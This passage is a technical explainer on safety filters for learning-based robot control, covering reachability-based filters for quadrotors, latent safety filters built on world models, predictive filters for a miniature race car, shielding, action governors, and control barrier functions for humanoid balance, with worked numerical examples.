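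Under the Gaussian process model, the bound contains the true disturbance with a probability of 95 per cent at any one state, but the probability that it does so at every state can be much lower. The proof by Fisac and colleagues does not require the bound to be correct at every state. For any α ≥ 0, the set of states with V ≥ α is control-invariant, and the drone can leave it only by crossing the curve V = α. If the bound is correct everywhere on one such curve, with α between zero and the value of V at the drone's current state, the safe policy can keep the drone inside that set, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

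But the safe policy must take over before the drone crosses that curve, and nobody knows which curve it is. One solution is to estimate the probability that such a curve exists and intervene when that probability falls too low. This requires joint probabilities over many points, and the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25 points at a time.

Between recomputations, new measurements keep updating the Gaussian process. The drone uses it to calculate the probability λ that the disturbance still lies within the old bound, checking only its current state so that the calculation can run in real time. If λ drops below a threshold, the safe policy takes over even when V is well above zero.

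Suppose the old estimate of the disturbance was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the bound is ±0.98. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.4 and leave the deviation unchanged, λ falls from 0.95 to 0.87. If they move it to 0.8, λ falls to 0.64. With a threshold of 0.7, the learner would keep control at an estimate of 0.4 but lose it at 0.8 until λ recovers. This check guarantees only that V will not fall at the current moment, with probability at least λ.

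### Three flights

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on two quadrotors, a Pelican and a lighter Hummingbird, in a room with a height limit of 2.8 m. Motion-capture cameras measured the state, an on-board controller handled sideways motion, and a reinforcement learning algorithm tuned the gains for vertical flight.

The learner started with its gains at zero and had to make the Pelican alternate between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The disturbance bound stayed at ±1.5 m/s², with no online check. The drone fell until it reached the boundary of the safe set, where the safe policy applied full thrust and stopped it just above the ground. Control then switched rapidly between the learner and the safe policy near the boundary. After about 40 seconds the learner began to climb towards its target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target altitude. After that, the safe policy intervened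 only during fast descents.

The interventions slowed learning because measurements taken while the safe policy controls the quadrotor contain little information about how the learner's own gains perform. A perfect filter does not reduce the best performance a learner can reach, but it can make the learner take longer to reach it.

**Updating the safe set.** In the second flight, the Pelican started with hand-tuned gains and the same bound. After 10 seconds of data, the computer took about 2 seconds to produce a new bound and safe set. This set was too large because it was based on so little data. The measured disturbances soon came close to the edge of the new bound, λ fell, and the safe policy repeatedly kept the drone away from the ground. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first, and the online check did not intervene again. The drone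 stayed inside the final safe set for the whole flight, including the time before the computer had produced it.

The Hummingbird followed a slow up-and-down path with a bound of ±2 m/s². After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a floor fan that blew sideways at the drone. The controllers for sideways motion had to make stronger corrections, which disturbed the vertical motion in a way the model did not include. The drone hit the ground repeatedly when it flew without the online check. With the check, it detected the discrepancy near the floor, retreated, and stayed out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

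Fisac and colleagues plot one flight with the check and one without, so the fan experiment demonstrates the method but gives no failure rate. The fan also suited the method because its effect increased gradually towards the floor, which let the drone measure a mild disturbance before it met a strong one. A sudden gust just above the ground might leave the drone no time to react.

### A trillion grid points

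The model of vertical flight has only two state variables, whereas a full model of a quadrotor has twelve. With 100 grid points per variable, the table for V has 10,000 entries for two variables and 10¹² for six, which take up 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry. If the 2-second computation in the second flight used 10,000 points, the same computer would need more than six years for six variables.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point to methods that split a large system into loosely connected parts. Because the computation takes so long, engineers usually compute safe sets before deployment, using a model that may be wrong. *A framework for online updates to safe sets for uncertain dynamics* (2020) proposes learning a safe policy in simulation, starting with a conservative safe set, and updating the set as the robot gathers data about its dynamics.

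### Replacing the table with a neural network

A neural network can represent V without a grid. According to *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), a 2019 paper by Fisac and others extended reachability to many state variables this way. The robot tries actions, usually in simulation, and records the resulting states. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network until its values roughly satisfy the recursion.

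The plain recursion has more than one solution, which is a problem for training. If V is −10 in every state and no margin is below −10, the recursion returns −10 everywhere, so a network that starts there would never improve. The grid computation avoids this by starting from V = l. For training, researchers use a discounted version, with a factor γ just below 1:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max_u V(x_next) }

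This equation has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting values when the values are stored exactly. But the discount gives extra weight to the present margin, which can hide a failure several steps away. On the grid, with the worst gusts included, the doomed state at h = 5 and s = 3 has a value of about −0.05 with γ = 0.9 but about 0.81 with γ = 0.8, so a filter using γ = 0.8 would treat it as safe.

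### A safe set learned from camera images

Some failures are hard to express as positions and speeds. A robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets can spill them, but nobody has a practical formula for the arm and bag positions in which this happens. A person can recognise a spill in a picture, though. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a "latent safety filter" on this basis.

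The method uses a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen after an action. An encoder first compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers z, the latent state, and the world model predicts the next z. The filter is then built in three stages:

1. Train a classifier on images labelled as failures or not. Its output serves as the margin l(z).
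2. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn the value function V(z) and a safety policy that maximises it. The robot does not have to fail again during this stage, because all the trials are imaginary.
3. On the robot, check each action that the task policy proposes, and switch to the safety policy when the value is too low.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a last stage in which the user sets the threshold at which the filter switches. A higher threshold makes the filter more cautious.

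Nakamura and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated Dubins' car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car has three state variables, so they could compare their results with a grid solution. They also simulated a robot lifting a block and ran hardware trials in which a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. There is no grid solution for the bag, so they could only judge those trials by counting spills.

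Nakamura and colleagues report on their project page that the filter occasionally let one or two Skittles fall out of the bag. They attribute this largely to the cameras being unable to see where the Skittles are inside it. A more serious failure occurred when the open end of the bag was out of view of both the wrist camera and the front camera.

### What a learned value function no longer guarantees

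The guarantee for the quadrotor follows from a recursion that holds at every state and for every disturbance within the bound. A margin can cover the small numerical error from the grid. A trained network satisfies the recursion only approximately, and mostly near its training data. If it gives a positive value to a state near the boundary where failure is unavoidable, the robot can leave the safe set there. The latent recursion also maximises over actions without minimising over disturbances, so even a perfectly trained value function would not provide the worst-case guarantee. The failure set comes from a classifier that can mislabel an image. Nakamura and colleagues state that their filter lacks formal assurances.

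Errors are most likely in unfamiliar situations. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy warn in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* that a latent filter may miss new hazards and confidently classify a risky situation as safe. Their remedy resembles the online check on the quadrotor. They measure the uncertainty of the world model's predictions, add it to the latent state, and treat high uncertainty as a failure to avoid. They report that, in simulation and on a real Franka arm, the filter detected potentially unsafe situations early and steered the arm back to familiar ones.

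Switching between two policies also makes the motion abrupt. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2026) wanted to correct the task policy's actions smoothly, which requires accurate values for those actions. They found that current training methods do not provide them, because the network learns only from data that the safety policy generates.

More training cannot restore information that the encoder has discarded. If a safe state and a dangerous one produce the same z, the filter must treat them alike. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how often this happens. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe transitions lie in such cells,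 the overlap is 20 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must then refuse at least those 200 safe transitions to reject every recorded unsafe transition.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use safety labels in a simulated task where a ball must move past a block: training a classifier on top of the world model, training the world model itself on the labels as well, and training a separate encoder only for safety. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Its filter rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. But no encoder can recover what the camera did not capture, such as the hidden opening of the bag.

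A learned filter can still have a statistical guarantee. The filter gives each action a danger score and refuses any action that scores at or above a threshold. Conformal calibration, which Mootz and colleagues use for all three designs, sets this threshold using unsafe actions that the network has not seen in training. With 199 such actions and an allowed miss rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of their scores. A new unsafe action then gets through with a probability of at most 5 per cent, however poor the network is, though a poor network refuses more safe actions.

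This guarantee is much weaker than the quadrotor's. It assumes that the hazards the robot meets resemble those in the calibration data, which may no longer hold if the task policy changes. It also needs a backup policy that works reliably from every state in the safe set. And it applies to each unsafe proposal separately, so the chance of at least one miss grows with every unsafe action the policy proposes.

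*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a learned value function with a threshold that changes during operation. This suits changing conditions better, but according to Mootz and colleagues, adaptive conformal inference bounds only a long-run average, so failures can still occur early on.

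## A model race car guarded by an emergency plan

A miniature race car's motion is described by six state variables: two for position, one for heading, and three for forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A precomputed table of its safe set would therefore be impractically large. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, kept such a car on its track without a table. Eighty times a second, their filter searches for an emergency plan that begins with the driver's command, respects all limits and ends in a small set of states known to be safe. If such a plan exists, the command is safe, so the filter can test whether a command belongs to the safe decision set without an explicit description of that set.

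### Searching for a plan

At each step the driver, who may be a person or a neural network, proposes an action u_d, which consists of a steering angle and a drivetrain command. The filter then chooses a plan of N actions, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that minimises

‖u_d − u₀‖²

under four conditions:

- x₀ is the car's current state;
- each later state follows from the model, x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i);
- every state keeps the car on the track, and every action respects the limits of the steering and the motor;
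- the last state, x_N, lies in the terminal set S_f, where a simple controller can keep the car safe for ever.

The car carries out only u₀, and the filter solves a new problem at the next step. If some valid plan begins with u_d, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, u₀ is the action closest to u_d that begins a valid plan. Engineers call this repeated planning model predictive control. Its usual form optimises performance on a task, whereas the filter minimises the change to the driver's command.

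A short plan can make the filter needlessly strict. Take the cart that brakes or accelerates at up to 4 m/s² and picks a new action every 0.1 s. It travels at 2 m/s, far from any wall, and the terminal set contains only states in which it stands still. Each step of full braking slows the cart by 0.4 m/s.

| Steps in the plan | Accelerations allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| 4 | none |
| 5 | −4 only |
| 6 | −4 to 0 |
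| 7 | −4 to 4 |

A larger terminal set has a similar effect to a longer plan. If the set also contains every state in which the car is moving at up to 1 m/s and has room to brake, a five-step plan is enough to allow every acceleration. Tearle and colleagues planned 60 steps ahead, or 0.75 s. Memory and computing time limit the length of the plan, so they worked on enlarging the terminal set.

They also added a small penalty on rapid changes in the planned actions to reduce chatter at the edge of the track. With this penalty, the filter may slightly alter even a safe command. They kept the effect small by giving much more weight to matching the driver's commands.

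### Why a valid plan is always available

Suppose the filter has found a valid plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that leads through the states x₀, …, x_N. The car applies u₀ and, if the model is exact, arrives at x₁. The filter can now drop the first action of the old plan and add one at the end:

u₁, u₂, …, u_{N−1}, κ(x_N)

Here κ is the simple controller paired with the terminal set. The new plan passes through x₁ to x_N, which all respected the limits in the old plan. Its final state, f(x_N, κ(x_N)), lies in S_f because κ keeps the car in that set, so the new plan is valid. By induction, one valid plan at the start guarantees a valid plan at every later step, whatever the driver proposes.

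Suppose the cart is 0.8 m from the wall at 2 m/s and the driver asks for full acceleration. With a long enough plan, the filter allows about 1.75 m/s² and plans full braking from then on. One step later, the rest of that plan still stops the cart in time. The filter may find a plan closer to the driver's next command, but if it doesn't, it can follow the existing one.

The proof needs an exact model, a terminal set that the car cannot leave under κ, and a valid first plan. The race car met the first two conditions only approximately.

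### Where every plan ends

The terminal set contains states close to steady driving along the centre line. On a bend of constant curvature, a car at a given speed can follow the centre line with a constant steering angle, a constant drivetrain command and a slight sideways slip. Tearle and colleagues linearised their model around this steady motion for 21 curvatures, from the tightest left bend to the tightest right bend, both with a radius of 0.4 m. They then solved a convex optimisation problem to find one gain matrix and one Lyapunov function x̄ᵀPx̄ that decreases at all 21 curvatures, where x̄ is the deviation from steady motion. The terminal set is the ellipsoid x̄ᵀPx̄ ≤ 1, made as large as the track and input limits allow.

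Tyre forces are not linear, so Tearle and colleagues also searched for a combination of state and curvature from which the nonlinear model would leave the ellipsoid. They ran the search from 1,000 random starting points and found none. This is good evidence that the model stays inside, but not a proof, because a numerical search can miss a counterexample.

The ellipsoid has another weakness where a straight meets a bend. The steady motion changes abruptly there, and the ellipsoid shifts with it, so a state that was inside may now be outside. Tearle and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not strictly cover these transitions, but they found the set conservative enough to handle them in practice. The filter also uses a rule of thumb to estimate how far along the track the car will be at the end of the plan, and this estimate determines which ellipsoid it uses.

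### A human driver and a neural network

The car was a 1:28-scale Kyosho Mini-Z on a track 0.80 m wide. Motion-capture cameras tracked it, and a laptop computed the commands and sent them by radio.

In the first experiment, a person drove a lap with a joystick. The driver began normally, and the filter's commands stayed close to the joystick's. Then the driver deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved towards the wall. The filter corrected the steering and throttle, and the car stayed on the track.

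In the second experiment, Tearle and colleagues trained a neural network to race by imitating an expert controller. They used a method called DAgger, which repeats three steps. The network drives, the expert labels each state the network visited with the action it would have chosen there, and the network retrains on all the data so far. Because the expert labels the states after the drive, it can plan further ahead than it could in real time. But DAgger lets a half-trained network drive, and a real car will crash unless something prevents it.

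During the first episode, the network tried to cut corners, and the filter intervened repeatedly. By the fifth episode (or the fourth, according to the figure's caption), the filter made almost no major corrections, and the network drove closer to the expert's racing line.

Tearle and colleagues present these results as plotted trajectories, coloured by the size of each correction. They do not report lap times, counts of interventions or violations, or a comparison with unfiltered driving. The experiments show that the filter can run at 80 Hz on a real car and still allow fast driving, but without these figures readers cannot tell how often it fails or how much it slows the car.

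Other projects use the same approach. *Chronos and CRS* (2022) includes the racing filter in its software for another miniature car and plots the car's path in simulation and on hardware. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies a predictive filter to a drifting vehicle.

### When the solver runs out of time

At 80 Hz, the solver has 12.5 ms for each plan. To meet this deadline, Tearle and colleagues used a solver that runs one round of approximation per step instead of continuing until the plan converges. They also turned the track limits and the terminal condition into soft constraints, so the car always receives a command, even when no valid plan exists. As a result, a solution no longer guarantees that the car will stay on the track.

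If the solver misses its deadline, the car can also fall back on the shifted plan by applying the next action of its last valid plan. A 60-step plan covers the next 59 steps, or about 0.74 s, and then κ can take over.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed the theory behind the race-car filter and made a similar fallback part of the algorithm. When their filter finds no plan of N steps, it looks for one of N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. The rest of the last valid plan is always a solution, so the filter doesn't need to add an action to the end of it. The terminal set therefore doesn't have to be invariant, as long as a known controller keeps the system within the limits forever once it has reached the set.

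### When the model is wrong

If the car does not arrive exactly where the model predicted, the shifted plan may leave the track, especially if the old plan ran along the edge. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits, and tighten them more for later steps of the plan.

Suppose that at every step the model misplaces the car by up to 1 mm sideways and steering corrections halve any existing deviation. The deviation is then at most 1 mm after one step, 1.5 mm after two, 1.75 mm after three and never more than 2 mm. The plan leaves these margins to the edge at x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on.

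When the car moves one step, the old x₃ becomes the new x₂, which needs 0.25 mm less margin. The latest error of 1 mm is halved twice by the time the car reaches that point, so it also comes to 0.25 mm. The freed margin equals the remaining error at every point, so the old plan, with corrections, is still valid. Without corrections, the margin would have to grow by 1 mm per step, to 60 mm at the end of a 60-step plan.

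In the general version, each limit at step i of the plan shrinks by the proportion

ε_i = ε·(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

where ε sets the margin for the first step and ρ describes how quickly feedback can remove a deviation (0.25 in the example). Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that for any ε there is a model error small enough for the filter to keep the system within its limits at all times, with a probability chosen in advance. The proof only needs a correcting controller to exist, because the filter replans at each step and never uses it. A robot whose solver fails would need an actual controller of this kind, since replaying the old actions unchanged would let errors build up.

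Their filter also confines its plans to states and actions for which the learned model is accurate enough. In a simulation, a learning algorithm had to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With the filter, it succeeded after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, with no violations, but it broke the limits when run without the filter. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Its margins were substantial, since with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 each 20-step plan had to end within about 19 degrees of hanging straight down instead of 30.

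The planning problem for the race car has no such margins. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor departures from the model assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution, and prove that it steers the system back towards states from which the original filter can find a valid plan. Their evidence for this recovery is the proof and numerical examples.

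### One backup policy instead of a search

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) replaces the search with a simulation. Before each action, the shield simulates one step of the learned policy, followed by up to N steps of a fixed backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches a known invariant set without breaking a limit, the robot takes the learned action. Otherwise it takes the backup action.

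The safety proof is again by induction. The backup policy can bring the robot to safety from its current state, so it can still do so after the robot follows it for one step. The robot takes a learned action only after the simulation has confirmed that the backup would also work from the next state. A missed deadline is harmless because the shield can treat an unfinished simulation as a failed one and use the backup.

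This method needs far less computation than an optimisation, but it makes larger corrections. If the cart is commanded to accelerate fully at 0.8 m, the shield applies full braking, whereas the predictive filter allows 1.75 m/s². A fixed backup policy can also rule out a safe manoeuvre. Suppose a car at 2 m/s can brake or accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s², and has to move 5 cm sideways to miss a post. It needs 0.5 m to stop but only about 0.32 m to swerve. A shield whose backup policy only brakes would have to intervene about 0.18 m earlier than a planner that could swerve.

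Bastani's backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy, which can itself be learned through reinforcement learning, is meant to bring the robot close to rest. A linear controller then holds it there, within a region that a separate computation has verified. The recovery policy needs no proof, because the shield simulates it each time. With a poor recovery policy, the shield accepts fewer learned actions, so the robot performs worse but remains safe.

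Bastani tested the shield on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole within 0.15 radians of upright. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe without the shield and travelled further than with it. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost no time in safe states, while the shielded one was safe throughout. When the shield had only the linear controller as its backup, the cart was also safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region around rest.

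The method assumes that the dynamics are known and not random. The verification used a polynomial approximation of the cart's dynamics, and Bastani acknowledges that the theoretical guarantee does not hold in that case. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the idea to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the dynamics and accepts states from which the backup policy recovers with high probability. If the shield runs at every training step, predicting the uncertainty takes up most of the training time.

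### The action governor

In *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) do most of the computation before the robot starts. The engineer supplies a nominal controller that steers the system towards a reference v, such as a target position, and computes a set Π of pairs (x, v), where x is a state of the system. For each pair in Π, if the nominal controller starts from x with reference v, the system must respect all limits for ever and return to Π at some later time, under every disturbance within the bounds.

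While the robot runs, the governor checks only one step ahead. An action is allowed if it respects the limits now and if the next state, paired with some reference, is in Π under every disturbance. The governor picks the allowed action closest to the proposed one. If no action is allowed, the nominal controller takes over until one is.

Requiring the system to return to the set eventually is weaker than requiring it never to leave. An arm may swing out of the set and back if it respects the limits on the way. The engineer therefore has more freedom in choosing Π, for instance to pick a shape that takes little memory. The governor also uses discrete-time models from the start, whereas most methods based on control barrier functions assume continuous time.

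The set is easy to compute for linear systems with linear limits. For other systems, Li and colleagues use a grid. They start with pairs near safe steady states and keep adding pairs whose next states, under every disturbance, are already in the set. Their example, with two state variables and one reference, has about 520,000 pairs on the grid, so this version soon reaches the same size limits as other grid methods.

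In the example, an unknown force acts on the system, and the governor treats it as a disturbance of at most 1. A learner estimated the force from data and reduced the average cost, while the governor prevented all violations during learning. One plotted run cannot be right as printed. It starts at position 14 with speed 6, and the position may not exceed 20. After one step the position is exactly 20, and even the strongest permitted braking leaves a speed of about 0.98, so the position must exceed 20 at the next step. The starting state or a limit is probably a misprint.

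### Plans that are safe under every plausible model

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) let a robot learn its dynamics in a single run without resets. They fit a Gaussian process to the measurements and keep every model that lies within its error bars. A plan is allowed only if it respects the limits and ends in a known safe set under all of these models and all disturbances within the bounds. The robot rarely goes all the way back to this set, because it replans whenever it has useful new data.

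A cart moving at 2 m/s with brakes that deliver between 3 and 4 m/s² must start braking 0.67 m from the wall. If a few measurements narrow the range to 3.4–3.6 m/s², it can wait until it is 0.59 m away.

Exploration is harder here than in SafeOpt, where the learner can try exactly the controller gains it chooses. A robot with unknown dynamics cannot steer precisely to the state it needs to learn about. Prajapat and colleagues solve this by choosing an admissible plan that passes through an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. If the robot follows the predicted path, it reaches that state and measures there. If it strays further than noise and small model errors can explain, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the path, and the data from there are informative.

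Their algorithm, SageDynX, explores only as much as the task requires. It compares the highest reward possible under any plausible model with the reward that the best admissible plan guarantees, and stops exploring when the two are close. If the cart's task is to brake as late as possible, these values are initially 0.67 m and 0.50 m, a gap of 0.17 m. After the measurements, the gap is about 0.03 m, so an engineer who tolerates a gap of 0.05 m can end the exploration.

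Prajapat and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the robot never breaks a limit and finds a nearly optimal safe policy after a bounded number of iterations. "Nearly optimal" here is relative to policies that the robot could discover without first trying unsafe ones, and it applies only to rewards over a finite horizon. The bounds in the analysis grow exponentially with the length of the plan if the dynamics magnify small differences.

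The proof assumes a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, the same quantity that engineers struggle to supply for SafeOpt. It also assumes that the robot starts in a safe set where its model of the dynamics is already accurate and where it can steer between any two states.

In tests on models of a drone with six state variables and a car with four, SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of two alternatives, one that did not learn and one that explored before optimising. The implementation checks a finite sample of models instead of all plausible ones, using a method that Prajapat and colleagues say preserves the guarantee. On a laptop with a graphics card, computing a plan for the car took 32 ms on average, or about 31 plans a second. The system that guarded the miniature race car computed 80 a second.

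## A humanoid that must not fall

Every emergency plan for the race car ends in a state where a simple controller can keep the car safe forever. For many robots, the easiest such state is a standstill. An arm bolted to the floor can usually apply its brakes, cut the power and stay where it is. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to keep correcting its balance, so it falls if the power fails. Stopping may therefore be outside its safe decision set.

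A fall can wreck a humanoid or injure someone nearby, so engineers treat falling as a failure in itself. Stability and safety therefore largely coincide for a biped, although they are separate properties for a vacuum cleaner. To find the robot's safe actions, an engineer first needs to know which states still allow it to avoid a fall.

### The capture point

The simplest useful model is an inverted pendulum, with the robot's whole mass m at one point, the centre of mass, which moves at a constant height z on a weightless leg. The ground pushes on the foot at the centre of pressure, which the robot can shift between heel and toe by pressing with its ankle. Let x be the horizontal position of the centre of mass, p that of the centre of pressure, and v the body's forward speed.

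The force from the ground points from p towards the centre of mass. Because the height stays constant, the vertical part of this force equals the weight mg. The horizontal part is then mg·(x − p)/z, and dividing by the mass gives

rate of change of v = ω²·(x − p), with ω = √(g/z)

A body ahead of its centre of pressure therefore accelerates forwards, which takes it further ahead. For a height of 0.9 m, ω is √(9.81/0.9), or about 3.3 per second.

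Now consider the point ξ = x + v/ω. It moves at the rate v + ω·(x − p), which is the same as

rate of change of ξ = ω·(ξ − p)

If the robot places p at ξ, this rate is zero, so ξ does not move. The body's speed is always ω·(ξ − x), so the body moves towards ξ, slows as it gets closer, and comes to rest above it. Jerry Pratt and colleagues named ξ the capture point in 2006. A robot can come to rest without taking a step only if its capture point lies under its foot. If ξ is beyond the toe, ξ − p is positive wherever the robot presses, and the capture point keeps moving away.

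Suppose the body is directly above the ankle and the toe is 0.10 m ahead. If the body is moving forward at 0.3 m/s, the capture point is 0.09 m ahead, so the robot can stay standing without a step. At 0.5 m/s, the capture point is 0.15 m ahead, beyond the toe, so the robot must step. It can stay standing without a step at speeds up to 0.33 m/s.

The model also gives the safe decision set. Suppose the robot picks a new centre of pressure every 0.1 s. During that time the distance between p and ξ grows by a factor of about 1.39, and ξ must still be under the foot at the end. With the heel 5 cm behind the ankle, the safe choices are as follows.

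| Speed | Capture point | Safe centre of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 3.0 cm | −5 to 10 cm (whole foot) |
| 0.2 m/s | 6.1 cm | −4.0 to 10 cm |
| 0.3 m/s | 9.1 cm | 6.8 to 10 cm |
| 0.33 m/s | 10.0 cm | 10 cm only |
| 0.5 m/s | 15.1 cm | none without a step |

As with the cart near the wall, the set shrinks to a single action before it becomes empty. A step enlarges it again by giving the robot a new place to press. At 0.5 m/s, the robot's best choice is to press with its toe while it swings the other leg forwards. The capture point starts 5 cm beyond the toe, and even with the toe pressing, this gap doubles every 0.21 s. If the new foot lands after 0.3 s, the capture point is 24 cm ahead of the old ankle. A foot that reaches only 15 cm, where the capture point started, lands too short.

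Locking every joint doesn't help at this speed either. A rigid robot tips over its toe if it has enough energy to lift its centre of mass past that point, and for this robot the limit is again about 0.33 m/s.

A weak ankle motor shrinks the set further. To hold a 100 kg robot's weight on a toe 0.10 m ahead, the ankle has to supply about 98 newton-metres. If its motor delivers at most 60, the centre of pressure can move only 6 cm forwards. The robot must then take a step whenever it is moving faster than 0.2 m/s, however long its foot is.

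The pendulum model leaves out swinging arms, bending at the waist and changes in height, all of which can help a real robot recover. It also assumes that the foot does not slip.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a safe set into a condition on the next action, much as a control Lyapunov function does for a target state. The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The action must then satisfy

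rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number. If h starts at h₀, it is always at least h₀·e^(−αt), so it can approach zero but never cross it. For a robot whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u, the chain rule again gives a linear limit on the action:

(∇h(x)·g(x))·u ≥ −α·h(x) − ∇h(x)·f(x)

Suppose h is the distance between a robot's hand and its own torso, and α is 10 per second. At 5 cm, the hand can approach the torso at up to 50 cm/s, and at 1 cm it can approach at up to 10 cm/s. Far from the torso, the condition hardly restricts the hand.

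Balance needs a more careful choice of h. An obvious candidate is 0.10 − x, which is positive as long as the body is behind the toe. But it changes at the rate −v, which doesn't contain the centre of pressure p, so the condition places no limit on the action. A common remedy, the exponential control barrier function, combines h with its rate of change:

h_e = (rate of change of h) + α·h = α·(0.10 − x − v/α)

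If α equals ω, h_e is ω·(0.10 − ξ), so it is positive exactly when the capture point is behind the toe.

For this pendulum, h_e is a valid barrier only if α is at most ω, about 3.3. With a larger α, the controller may have permissible actions for a while and then run out. With α = 10, for example, h_e is positive at 0.5 m/s, although the robot can no longer stand at that speed. With α = 2, h_e excludes speeds above 0.2 m/s, which is safe but stricter than necessary.

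### The smallest change to a command

To change a proposed action u_des as little as possible, a safety filter based on a barrier function solves the quadratic program

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to the barrier condition

If u_des violates a single condition a·u ≥ b, the solution is

u = u_des + a·(b − a·u_des)/‖a‖²

Suppose two joints move a hand. Turning the first at 1 radian per second moves the hand away from the torso at 0.3 m/s, and turning the second at the same speed moves it away at 0.4 m/s. The task controller commands −1 radian per second from both, so the hand would approach the torso at 0.7 m/s. At a distance of 2 cm and with α = 10, the limit is 0.2 m/s. The filter changes the joint speeds to −0.4 and −0.2 radians per second. It corrects the second joint more because that joint has more effect on the distance.

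Engineers often add a Lyapunov condition to the same program so that the robot also makes progress towards its target. This condition can conflict with the barrier. Suppose a hand is 5 cm from its target, with an obstacle 1 cm ahead. The Lyapunov condition may require the hand to approach at 10 cm/s, while the barrier with α = 5 allows only 5 cm/s.

The usual practice is to keep the barrier condition hard and relax the Lyapunov condition by an amount δ:

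minimise ‖u − u_des‖² + w·δ² subject to

rate of change of V ≤ −c·V + δ

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

With a large weight w, the program relaxes the Lyapunov condition only as far as necessary. The hand then approaches at 5 cm/s, slows and stops at the obstacle. It may stay there forever, because V no longer has to decrease at the required rate.

A humanoid's designer has to check what the relaxed condition describes. Relaxing a condition on the movement of a hand delays a task, but relaxing one on the body's balance can make the robot fall, so the limits that keep it upright belong among the hard constraints.

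### When no action is left

Hard constraints can make the program infeasible even when each is reasonable. Suppose an object approaches a hand at 40 cm/s and is 1 cm away. With α = 10, the hand must retreat at 30 cm/s or more. If the arm is also 2 cm short of its permitted reach, a second barrier caps its extension speed at 20 cm/s, so the hand cannot satisfy both constraints.

A robot with more joints can resolve this conflict by also moving its shoulder. If the shoulder moves back at 10 cm/s, the hand can retreat at 30 cm/s while the arm extends at only 20 cm/s. But if the whole body moves back at 10 cm/s, the capture point shifts back by 3 cm. Resolving the conflict at the hand this way could therefore make a robot fall if it is already close to tipping backwards.

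Motor limits can also make the program infeasible. A barrier may require a braking torque that the motor can't produce, just as the pendulum's barrier with α = 10 eventually requires the robot to press beyond its toe. If the designer omits the motor limits, the program still returns an answer, but the robot can't carry it out.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* that several barriers can conflict. They saw no infeasible programs on their humanoid, TOCABI, and credit the many spare joints in its upper body. For robots with fewer joints, they suggest relaxing the barriers but note that this may give up the safety guarantee.

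### TOCABI's three layers

TOCABI is about 1.8 m tall and weighs about 100 kg. It has 33 joints: 16 in the arms, 12 in the legs, three in the waist and two in the neck. Its controller runs 2,000 times a second, so each cycle lasts half a millisecond. In each cycle it goes through three layers:

1. A motion planner computes joint speeds for the current tasks. It handles them in order of priority, so that a less important task cannot disturb a more important one.
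2. A barrier-function filter makes the smallest change to these speeds that respects the joint limits, keeps the robot's parts from hitting each other, avoids obstacles and keeps the hands within reach.
3. A second quadratic program computes the joint torques and the forces at the feet. It follows the filtered motion as closely as it can, subject to the robot's equations of motion and to hard limits that keep the feet from lifting, slipping or tipping.

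The filter doesn't need an exponential barrier because its action is a set of joint speeds, which appear directly in the rate of change of every distance.

The third layer controls balance. Its hard limits keep the centre of pressure under the feet, which is necessary but not sufficient for staying upright. At 0.5 m/s, for example, the pendulum can press with its toe and keep its foot flat, but it still falls unless it steps. Lee and colleagues therefore also need a controller that plans suitable foot forces. They concede that the robot may lose its balance if the ground's height or friction is uncertain.

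The published programs contain no limits on motor torque. The controller also adds feedback torques after the third layer computes its solution, so the torques that reach the motors can differ from those that met the foot limits.

### Allowing for tracking error

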